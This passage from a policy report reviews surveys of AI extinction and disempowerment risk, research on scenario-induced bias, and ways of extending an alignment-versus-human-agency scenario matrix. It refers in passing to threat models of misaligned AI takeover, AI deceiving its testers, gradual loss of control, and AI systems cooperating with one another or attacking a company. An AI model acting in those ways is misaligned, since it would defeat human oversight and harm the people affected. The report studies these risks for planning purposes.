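The best-known estimates come from a series of surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in 2026. According to Globaia, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 10%, twice that of the 2023 round.

In that 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart and their co-authors surveyed 2,778 researchers and used three versions of the question, each for a different group:

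| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The probability that they do so within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

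The last version comes closest to describing a single quadrant. It covers an extreme part of "misaligned, agency lost", because it requires both that people fail to control AI and that they lose their agency or their lives. This outcome cannot be more likely than the one in the first version, since failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have raised the estimates. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

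Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that such questions themselves promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Some answers may indeed be reactions to the question rather than settled opinions. But the survey also asked about good outcomes, and many respondents took both possibilities seriously. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

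A commenter on *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a LessWrong post, suggested that some respondents might think severe disempowerment is good, which would explain why estimates of disempowerment and of bad outcomes differ. Someone who looks forward to benevolent AI rule could consistently say that disempowerment is likely and disaster unlikely. The survey's question about disempowerment also covers the whole "agency lost" row, at least where the loss is permanent and severe. It includes both a dictator with obedient AI and an AI takeover, so the answers can't be divided between the matrix's two columns.

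The survey's threshold, "permanent and severe", is much stricter than the government's, which is met if staff can't put a law into effect within a month. A researcher could answer 10% to the survey and 50% to the government's question without contradiction, so the 2024 figure is no reason for the government to lower its own estimate.

The estimates depend on who answers at least as much as on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard University event on AI risk a slightly changed version of the first question. Before the event, their average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried about the risk already, and AI had also advanced a lot in the two years between the surveys.

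Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, are at the other extreme. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their numbers. The median superforecaster put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. Extinction is also a much narrower outcome than the loss of agency, so these figures are a lower limit for the "agency lost" row rather than an estimate of it.

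Because the tournament set a date, its forecasts can be converted into risks over shorter periods. Globaia uses the formula 1 − P = (1 − p)⁷⁵, where P is the chance of disaster by 2100 and p is the chance in any one year, to convert the experts' 3% into about 1 in 2,500 a year. At that rate, the chance of extinction by 2040 would be about 0.6%. But the formula assumes the same risk every year, which is hard to believe of a technology that changes this fast. The 10% from the latest AI Impacts survey can't be converted because the question has no date.

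Recent AI progress gives planners some reason to doubt forecasts like these. Sarma and colleagues mention a 2025 forecast in which a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. AI solved one in September 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert expected AI to manage software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes. Neither result is much evidence about disempowerment, but experts who underestimate the speed of AI may also underestimate how soon the matrix will matter.

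### Worry is not probability

Several surveys measure what people worry about, and journalists often report the results as if they were forecasts. In a survey described by Karanam, of University College London, only 3% of AI researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. More were most worried about malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone who gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

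The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* could each name three top concerns for 2025 to 2030 from 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, with only 26.8%, and the centralisation of power, which bears directly on agency, came second with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but 20th in severity, as rated by experts on each risk. Ranking threats to agency by how many people mention them would therefore give a different order from ranking them by expected harm.

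Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. This sign of alarm is more recent than any of the probability estimates, but it reflects an opinion about policy, which a researcher could hold whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 50%.

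### Forecasts for each axis

Estimates of alignment on its own are scarce. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* describes a May 2021 survey of staff at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median of the 44 answers was 30%. The question uses almost exactly the opening grid's definition of misalignment, but adds a catastrophic outcome. Misalignment that people noticed and corrected wouldn't count, so the figure leaves out most of "misaligned, agency kept". It also comes from people who had mostly chosen to work on the problem, and it is more than five years old.

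In their 2021 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett came close to dividing the "agency lost" row between aligned and misaligned AI. They asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among several explanations. These included a takeover by a single superintelligence, a gradual loss of control to systems that pursue the wrong goals, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. Misuse would mostly belong in "aligned, agency lost", and the takeover in "misaligned, agency lost". The 75 researchers who replied disagreed considerably about which explanation was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers.

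Multiplying such an answer by the chance of a catastrophe gives the probability of a quadrant. For example, if misuse accounts for 20% of catastrophes and the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, the chance of a catastrophe through misuse is 2%, a tenth of what the 20% alone suggests.

The most direct question about agency comes from *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), by the Pew Research Center and Elon University. In summer 2022, Janna Anderson and Lee Rainie asked technology experts whether, by 2035, AI-powered systems would be designed to let people easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 who replied, 56% said no and 44% said yes. The sample wasn't random, and the question is about how companies will design their products, which isn't quite the same as who will be in control.

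The 56% is the share of respondents who said no, not a probability. If everyone who said no thought that outcome at least 50% likely, and everyone who said yes thought it at most 50% likely, the group's average probability could be anything from 28% to 78%. The 2021 survey's 30% and the 2022 canvass's 56% are also not comparable figures for the two axes, because the first is a median probability of a catastrophe, the second is a share of votes about product design, and different people answered.

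The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel answered a narrower question, about AI's effects in the United States over 20 years. Among the experts, 58.3% expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions. Only 36.9% of the public agreed, and 39% expected people to get worse. However, 68.4% of the experts expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. Better decision-making would help people keep their agency, but only over decisions that people still make.

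Polls of the public get closer to asking about two outcomes together. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 63% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for humans to control and 53% thought it was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Those totals don't show how many people believed both. By the same reasoning as for x, that share must be between 16% and 53%. A table of each person's pair of answers would give the exact share, but it still wouldn't measure how likely the two outcomes are to happen together.

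### Asking for the joint outcome

None of these surveys collected probabilities for all four combinations of alignment and agency. The AI Impacts question about inability to control AI covers an extreme part of one quadrant, and Clarke and colleagues divided probability among types of catastrophe, assuming one had already happened. The surveys almost entirely omit "misaligned, agency kept", because people who study catastrophes have little reason to ask about a future in which people catch the AI's faults in time.

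A survey could easily collect the missing numbers with only three questions, all using the same definitions and the same date. Respondents would estimate how likely AI systems are to be aligned, how likely people are to keep their agency if the systems are aligned, and how likely people are to keep it if they aren't. Each person's answers determine the probabilities that person gives to all four cells.

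The order of the arithmetic matters when combining experts' estimates. Suppose one expert gives alignment a probability of 0.9, and agency 0.9 if AI is aligned. Another gives 0.5 and 0.4. Their averages are 0.7 and 0.65, the same figures as in the government's example, and multiplying them gives 0.455 for "aligned, agency kept". But the first expert's own probability for that quadrant is 0.81 and the second's is 0.2, which average 0.505. The results differ because the expert who is more hopeful about alignment is also more hopeful about agency. Publishing only the average answers would hide this, so a survey should calculate each person's quadrant probabilities first and show how far apart they are. Neither expert here gives a probability close to 50%, and a government would learn more from asking them why they differ than from the average.

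## How do scenarios change people's judgement?

A government that wants probabilities for its quadrants will probably ask people who have just read four stories about them. If the stories change the estimates, the result can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with students, but a few researchers have also tested professional forecasters and planners.

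### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

In *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) describe an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland.

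The average estimate was 0.14% for the break in relations alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, even though the two events together can't be more probable than the break alone. The break alone also covers futures in which relations collapse for other reasons, such as a spy scandal or a shot-down airliner.

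Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, a single, outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Asked which was more probable, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The students may have taken the shorter statement to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist, but when doctors made the same kind of error about a patient's symptoms, 60 of the 62 who answered a follow-up question said they hadn't read it that way. At the congress, each forecaster saw only one version, so no second statement could suggest such a reading.

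Scenarios seem to be especially persuasive when they include a cause. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, because one man's age doesn't help to explain another's heart attack. People naturally ask how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred, and their answer to that easier question raises their estimate of both happening.

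The same mechanism could affect an AI matrix. Suppose one official estimates the chance that people will lose their agency by 2040, and another estimates the chance that by then an AI system will deceive its testers, take over the power supply and leave people without agency. The second official may well give the higher number. The conjunction fallacy may also explain why AI researchers gave higher estimates in the 2023 survey when the question mentioned a loss of control.

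Stories can also make people overestimate the chance of futures that need many things to go right. If a plan has ten independent steps that must all succeed, and each has a 90% chance, the whole plan has only a 35% chance. A writer can show the plan working in one story, but would need many stories to cover the ways it could fail. For example, a story in which a government steadily builds up independent testing, trained staff and international agreements could make "aligned, agency kept" look more likely than it is.

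Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way of judging probability. They also found that small changes to a question considerably reduced errors. In a version of the heart attack problem that asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. This share fell to 31% when students also had to estimate how many men were over 55, to 25% when they had to think of 100 men rather than percentages, and to 11% with both changes.

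### Do scenarios make people less sure?

Scenario planners often hope to correct overconfidence, which makes people expect the future to stay within too narrow a range. Researchers usually measure this by asking for a best estimate of some quantity and a range that the person is 90% sure will contain the true value. A wider range means the person is less certain.

In Schoemaker's (1993) *Multiple Scenario Development*, MBA students made forecasts about strategic issues they had chosen themselves, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios. There was no control group, so some of them might have widened their ranges simply because they had thought about the question twice.

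The effect also depended on the task. According to a note in Schoemaker's later article *Scenario Planning* (MIT Sloan Management Review), people who had to think of reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes narrowed their ranges because they didn't believe their own reasons. An official who had to explain how AI could end self-government by 2040 might likewise come up with a weak story and conclude that it couldn't happen.

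Schoemaker suggested that scenario planning works by using one bias against another. The conjunction fallacy makes unusual futures seem more likely, which offsets people's overconfidence in the future they already expect. But the two errors may not be the same size, so someone who began with a fairly good estimate could end up with a worse one.

Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*. Their 186 participants read zero, one or two scenarios, then forecast how a quantity such as Chicago's murder rate would change over the next 50 years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

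The two results are partly compatible, because the researchers measured different things. Schoemaker looked at how wide a range people gave, whereas Kuhn and Sniezek also asked how confident people were in their forecasts. Someone who has read two stories about Chicago may accept that a wide range of murder rates is possible, yet feel better informed and therefore surer of their best guess. Kuhn and Sniezek found that people's uncertainty about the possible values depended on the number and type of scenarios they read, but their confidence rose in every case.

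A minister could show the same combination after a workshop on AI, agreeing that all four quadrants are possible but defending their preferred policy more firmly than before. The organisers would miss this if they asked only whether the workshop had opened the minister's mind.

### Three workshops with transport experts

Students forecasting murder rates are in a very different position from officials choosing policies. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied a closer case, three workshops at American transport agencies. The agencies chose executives, planners and other experts for their knowledge of the region. These participants judged real proposals for roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon, knowing that the agencies would take their views into account. The researchers had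 built four scenarios by crossing two axes, so the study tested a real matrix.

Each expert read one scenario, assigned at random within each type of organisation. On the day, the experts discussed that scenario in a group and used poker chips to divide 100 points among the proposed investments. They could also veto any they considered wasteful. All the groups then met, presented their scenarios and looked for investments that were useful in most of them. The experts filled in the same questionnaire before reading their scenario, after working on it, and after seeing the others.

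The experts' average confidence barely changed. At the second workshop, held at a seaport, it was 81.1% before the scenarios and 81.4% at the end. But experts changed their recommendation, their confidence in it, or both in 55% of cases at the first workshop and 69% at the second. Some became surer and others less sure, and the changes cancelled out. The results therefore fit neither Schoemaker's finding nor Kuhn and Sniezek's.

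Individual judgements tended to move with the scenario that the expert had worked on:

| Changed judgements at the seaport, after one scenario | Became more favourable | Became less favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Investments that the group found useful in its scenario | 63% | 37% |
| Investments that the group found wasteful in its scenario | 31% | 69% |
| All investments | 47% | 53% |

This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful. An expert who came to favour a new railway for any reason would probably both vote for it and rate it more highly on the questionnaire. Still, the pattern is a reason to have officials work on more than one quadrant. A group that spent the morning on "misaligned, agency kept" might come to favour the licence for frontier training, while a group that worked on "aligned, agency lost" might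 come to oppose it.

The experts who were surest at the start changed their judgements least. At both workshops, they revised about 36% of the judgements they had made with the highest level of confidence, compared with 56% of all judgements at the first workshop and 71% at the second. Part of the gap comes from the scale, since someone who starts at the highest level of confidence can't move any higher. But the gap may also mean that scenarios have the least effect on the people who most need to reconsider.

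The third workshop provides the best evidence for a practical benefit. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside and decide later. Experts chose the least flexible option 65% of the time before the scenarios and 50% afterwards. The share of choices for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%, and for the most flexible from 7% to 11%.

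Phadnis and colleagues had no control group at any of the workshops, because the agencies wanted to use everyone's advice. A day of discussion with well-informed colleagues might have made the experts more cautious even without scenarios. The questionnaire also described how flexible each option was. And since each of the 27 experts made 13 recommendations, the 351 answers were not independent, though the statistical test treated them as independent.

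Even so, one would hope that considering several futures shifts people towards flexibility. After such an exercise, a ministry might prefer an AI contract it could leave at a year's notice to a cheaper one that lasted 15 years. Whether that is the better choice depends on how much the flexibility costs, which the study did not examine.

### Do scenarios make forecasts more accurate?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting political forecasts from experts and comparing them with events. In *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, Collins explains that Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many small ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes' forecasts were more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

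Scenarios seem to have affected the foxes more than the hedgehogs. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a scenario made people think it more likely, particularly if it involved change rather than the status quo. The effect was stronger for experts than for educated non-specialists. As people considered more scenarios, they raised the probability of each without lowering the others, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive alternatives added up to well over 100%, and more detail made the problem worse.

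Suppose a team gives its four quadrants 40%, 30%, 20% and 50%, a total of 140%. The team may then divide everything by 1.4 to get about 29%, 21%, 14% and 36%. The new figures add up to 100%, but if "misaligned, agency lost" received 50% only because its author wrote the longest story, it still ranks highest for a bad reason. When researchers pointed out the same kind of error to Tetlock's forecasters, foxes did something similar, moving towards the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise, while hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts. Limited evidence suggested that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially those of the foxes, who were the most easily carried away even though their open-mindedness usually helped them.

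A larger study gave a more favourable result. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned participants to about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, the same amount of training in probability, or no training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). The first-year comparison covered 1,593 people, who worked alone, alone but knowing other people's forecasts, or in teams.

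Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught people to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases. People with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training, but less accurate than those with probability training. The researchers dropped scenario training in the second year.

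They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. These are the average scores for two groups, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| When people made the forecast | Alone: none | Alone: scenario | Alone: probability | Team: none | Team: scenario | Team: probability |
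|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Scenario training appears to have helped most in the first week, when people knew least. That would make sense if it mainly helped people think of outcomes that the news later made obvious, though the individual differences are small. The benefit doesn't contradict Tetlock's results, because Mellers and colleagues warned their trainees against two mistakes that Tetlock's experts had made, predicting too much change and giving probabilities that added up to more than 1. Because the study tested scenarios together with instructions for avoiding their side effects, it can't show how well scenarios work alone.

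Later tournaments strengthened the case for probability training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training in avoiding biases improved accuracy by 6% to 11% across four years. A team with a free hour before estimating quadrant probabilities should probably use it for this training rather than for writing a fifth scenario.

Best-case and worst-case scenarios can be particularly harmful to people's judgement when they also have data. In Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal's *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* (2019), 68 business students saw 20 weeks of sales figures for each of six phones and tablets and forecast the next week's sales. The researchers generated the figures randomly around an average of 125, so 125 was always the best forecast. Students without scenarios missed it by 16.9 units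 on average, while those who also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario missed it by about 24 and were just as overconfident. Ordinary forecasting software missed it by 10.7.

The students seem to have looked for the scenario that matched the latest figure and ignored the other. A random rise in sales seemed to confirm the optimistic scenario. Officials using an AI matrix could easily do the same with the news. "Misaligned, agency lost" will seem to be coming true after a month in which AI agents attack another company, but not after a quiet month.

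Giving a probability for every quadrant doesn't reliably protect a team from overconfidence. Hu and Simmons (2019) ran ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other people's preferences. They expected that having to say how likely each possible outcome was would make people less overconfident, but it usually made them more so, apparently by reinforcing what they already believed. A government may still need the four probabilities to make a decision.

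### Plausible, probable and surprising

Many scenario planners would reply that these experiments test the wrong thing, because planners ask what is plausible rather than probable. In theory, this frees people from extrapolating from the past.

Derbyshire and colleagues tested this theory on the step of the standard method where planners give each cluster of driving forces two extreme outcomes. In autumn 2021, 264 people with university degrees, recruited online, studied diagrams of what drives Covid deaths and house prices. They also saw the latest figures (2,989 deaths in England in August and a median British house price of £264,244). They then gave a high and a low value for deaths the following February and house prices the following August. One group had to give "probable" values, another "plausible" values and the third "surprising" values. The diagrams came in a simple and a complex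 version, and each participant saw one of each.

The average gap between the high and low values was as follows:

| Prompt | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram | Monthly deaths, simple diagram | Monthly deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |

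"Plausible" and "probable" produced similar answers, and in two of the four columns the plausible range was slightly narrower. Across both diagrams, the plausible range was significantly wider than the probable one only for house prices, and only on a one-sided test, which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction. "Surprising" clearly widened the range for house prices. The evidence on Covid is weaker, because a few enormous answers seem to have produced the 39,935, and because with the complex diagram "surprising" widened the range no more than "plausible" did. The complexity of the diagram had no reliable effect.

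After the task, participants rated statements such as "has happened many times before" and "another outcome was strongly expected" for how well they described the word they had been given. Participants clearly distinguished surprising outcomes from the rest, but some distinguished less clearly between plausible and probable ones. They apparently judge plausibility largely by comparison with what they already know, and people estimate probability in much the same way.

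Planners in the intuitive logics tradition can still decline to attach numbers to their scenarios, for their usual reasons, but they can't assume that the word "plausible" gets people to think beyond what they ordinarily expect. If it doesn't, the four quadrants may cover only the middle of the range of possible outcomes, and readers will think they have seen the extremes.

The remedy is easy, since a team only has to replace the word "plausible" with "surprising". In the earlier example, the plausible outcomes for the ageing population were slightly more pensioners than expected or slightly fewer. A participant who had to name a surprising outcome might suggest that AI-designed medicines had greatly increased the number of people over 90, which would change both the jobs cluster and the government's budget. However, Derbyshire and colleagues measured the width of the ranges, not their quality.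 Anyone can widen a range by naming absurd numbers, so the team still has to reject those.

The participants were not experts, worked alone and spent about 20 minutes on the task. A real exercise can last several days, and other people's objections may broaden a participant's thinking more than the wording of the instructions does.

### What this means for an AI matrix

None of these experiments tested a matrix about AI. The transport workshops come closest, because they used two-axis scenarios with experts who had a stake in the subject. But people have long built roads and ports and know roughly what happens when a country has too few of them. Nobody has comparable experience of transformative AI, so scenarios may influence people's judgement of it more.

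The conjunction fallacy is the finding most likely to apply to AI scenario matrices. Tversky and Kahneman found it in students, doctors and professional forecasters, on subjects from tennis to diplomacy, and each quadrant of a matrix is a conjunction of two outcomes. The evidence on confidence is too mixed to predict how an AI workshop would affect it. A workshop could plausibly make participants' thinking more flexible, but the evidence for this comes from one workshop without a control group.

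Showing the four quadrants side by side may change how people judge each one. In two experiments described in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people forecast product sales and a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Their forecasts depended on whether they had also seen the opposite scenario, which shouldn't matter because each scenario describes a separate world. An official might similarly judge "aligned, agency lost" to be fairly harmless because it appears next to "misaligned, agency lost".

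A team can reduce several of these problems by having participants write down their probabilities privately before anyone tells a story, and again afterwards. The team can then see how much the stories changed the estimates and ask whether the stories contained any new evidence. The questions could also follow the format that worked best when people were asked about heart attacks: "Imagine 100 countries like ours. In how many is AI aligned in 2040? In how many do people keep their agency? In how many are both true?" Imaginary countries are less concrete than men in a health survey, so the benefit might be smaller.

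A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred officials to read four full narratives, only the definitions of the four quadrants, or an ordinary AI briefing as long as the narratives. All the officials would then estimate the probabilities of the same events and choose between the same policies, some easier to reverse than others. If those who read the narratives gave higher probabilities than those who read only the definitions, the difference would come from the storytelling. If they also chose more reversible policies than those who read the briefing, planners would have much better evidence than they have now that the narratives are worth writing.

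## What is lost by keeping only two axes?

A matrix of agency and alignment does not show how fast AI improves, who controls it, how many AI systems compete, or in what order events happen. Any of these can change what a government should do. Careful questioning can correct some of the errors that stories cause, but it can't restore what a team left out when it chose its axes.

Two countries could both be in "aligned, agency lost" in 2040 for different reasons. In the first, one company owns the only AI system good enough to run a modern economy. The system does exactly what the directors intend, and parliament passes the laws they want because they could withdraw the service if it refused. In the second, thousands of companies and public bodies use obedient AI systems from dozens of suppliers. Any that stop to consult people lose business to faster competitors, so hardly any do, and parliament's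 decisions come too late to matter.

The first country needs more competition. Its government could break up the company or force it to share its technology with rivals. The second needs less, so its government might let competitors agree to keep people in charge of certain decisions, an agreement that competition law could otherwise forbid. Each remedy would do harm in the other country, because new rivals would increase the pressure in the second and relaxing competition law would protect the monopoly in the first. A team that wrote only one story for this quadrant would probably recommend whichever remedy suited that story.

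Speed matters too. If the company in the first country took 20 years to reach its position, the government could bring an ordinary competition case against it. If it took 18 months, the company would be able to ignore the court before the case ended.

The number of AI systems matters most when they are misaligned. A ministry that uses systems from five developers can have one check another's work, and can switch one off while the others keep running. But five systems with similar training may share a fault, or cooperate with each other, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

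### The order of events

A quadrant describes a country at one date, and the country may pass through several quadrants before then. If a team assigns the country a quadrant for each of 2030, 2035 and 2040, there are 4³ = 64 possible sequences, and 16 of them end in each quadrant.

For example, one country might reach "aligned, agency lost" through an emergency. A misaligned system cripples its banks in 2031, the government puts all AI under military control, and engineers fix the alignment problem, but the government never gives up its emergency powers. Another country might get there by handing routine decisions to AI one at a time. An automatic expiry date for emergency powers could have prevented the loss of agency in the first country but not in the second. A policy also has to survive the quadrants a country passes through on the way. A public fund meant to help citizens in 2040 can't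 do so if the banking crisis of 2031 bankrupts it.

*Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) uses the atomic bomb to argue that timing matters. The physicist Leo Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, chemists in Germany discovered fission in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, near the end of a world war. If the physics had been ready in the early 1930s, countries in an economic depression, some ruled by dictators, might have built the bomb first. Nobody can know what would have followed, but the political and economic conditions would have been very different.

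They therefore recommend writing one set of scenarios about AI and another about society, then "injecting" each AI scenario into each social one. Suppose AI that can run a ministry arrives in 2032. A country at peace might try it in one department for two years, while a country at war might let it manage supplies and payments within weeks. Even if the AI were equally well aligned in both, the two countries could end up in different quadrants.

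Virmajoki and Laakkonen give the example of AI that finds connections between research in different subjects. Even an excellent tool changes little in a university whose departments keep to themselves, but it could speed up joint work where the university already encourages it, though researchers might rely on it too much. The point is sensible, but the example is hypothetical, and the table that summarises it is itself a two-by-two grid. The approach also works best if society changes slowly compared with AI, and transformative AI could change a society so much that the social scenario no longer fits it.

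### Turning each end into a question

Some futures are missing because of how planners define the axes they keep. *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) calls a distinction "true" if everything falls on exactly one side of it. "Aligned" versus "not aligned" is a true distinction, but "capitalist" versus "socialist" is not, because a feudal society is neither. The paper proposes turning each end of such an axis into a separate yes-or-no question.

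They apply this to a published matrix about digital technology. One of its axes runs from laissez-faire to proactive government, and the other from managing business processes to managing collaboration. Treating each of the four ends as a separate yes-or-no question gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, of which the matrix shows only four. In one of the missing futures, where all four answers are yes, the state builds up new industries itself but competes with private companies in an otherwise laissez-faire economy.

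The fuller description of the agency axis suggested earlier has the same weakness. People make the main decisions at one end, and AI systems make most of them at the other. A single axis cannot represent a country where neither is true, as in the breakdown that Chin and colleagues describe, in which nobody is in control. Asking about people and AI systems as two separate questions would allow for this case.

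Roth and colleagues also want planners to include a "null scenario", in which none of the chosen factors plays a key role. This is useful because a war or a pandemic could shape 2040 more than AI does. However, they represent the null scenario as the row where every answer is no. If the questions are whether AI is aligned and whether people keep their agency, that row is "misaligned, agency lost", where both factors matter greatly. A team would do better to ask separately whether AI will determine the outcome at all.

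Each yes-or-no question doubles the number of rows in the table, so ten questions produce 1,024 rows. Yes-or-no answers also discard differences of degree, which matter a lot for agency. Roth and colleagues accept that an ordinary matrix is good enough if its distinctions are true and it doesn't oversimplify the problem.

### Five factors and 243 combinations

Morphological analysis, which GO-Science used to build its scenarios, allows more than two states per factor. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, treats a two-axis grid as a small example of the same method. A team starts by choosing factors and listing the states of each:

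| Factor | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | AI does what its users intend | AI does so with frequent exceptions | AI pursues aims nobody gave it |
| Human agency | People make the main decisions | People can reverse some decisions | People confirm what AI has settled |
| Time for AI to go from matching experts to far surpassing them | Decades | Years | Months |
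| Organisations that control the best AI | Many | A few | One |
| Rival AI systems | Many | A few | One |

Choosing one state from each row gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The team compares the states in pairs instead of reading every combination. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 cells, so there are 90 cells to check. The reduction in work grows quickly as factors and states are added. In an example from Ritchey (2015), 144 checks cover 768 combinations. Seven factors with six states each have 279,936 combinations but need only 756 checks.

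For each cell, the team asks whether the two states can exist together, and some pairs are logically impossible. If every organisation controls at least one system of its own, there can't be fewer rival systems than organisations. This rules out many organisations with a few systems, many organisations with one system, and a few organisations with one system. Excluding each cell removes 27 combinations, which leaves 162.

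Other pairs are logically possible but implausible. If AI advances very quickly within months, many organisations are unlikely to all keep up with the leader. Excluding that pair removes nine more combinations and leaves 153. Ritchey also allows teams to exclude futures for normative reasons, provided they do so carefully and label the exclusions clearly. But a government preparing for disasters should not exclude a future because it is unacceptable.

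The team can now fix one factor and see which combinations remain. If many organisations control the best AI, for example, only 18 do. More importantly, each pairing of an alignment state with an agency state still contains 17 combinations of the other three factors. The two countries with opposite needs are both among the 17 in which AI does what its users intend and people merely confirm its decisions.

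Crossing out four cells removed 37% of the combinations here. According to Ritchey, a typical exercise removes 90% or even 99%. A team can remove that many without crossing out most of the cells, because each combination has to pass all ten pairwise checks. If the team crossed out a third of the cells in each pair at random, about four of the 243 combinations would survive on average. A strict team can therefore lose a strange but important future without noticing, and Ritchey advises keeping an open mind about combinations that look odd at first.

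Pairwise checks can also miss a conflict among three factors. Misaligned AI can exist while people make the main decisions, and either can exist while AI improves within months, but all three together seem very unlikely. Excluding that triplet, as CFG did with some of its own combinations, removes five more combinations and leaves 148. If the team instead excluded every combination in which AI pursues its own aims and people make the main decisions, that single judgement would remove the "misaligned, agency kept" corner.

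### From 15 million combinations to four stories

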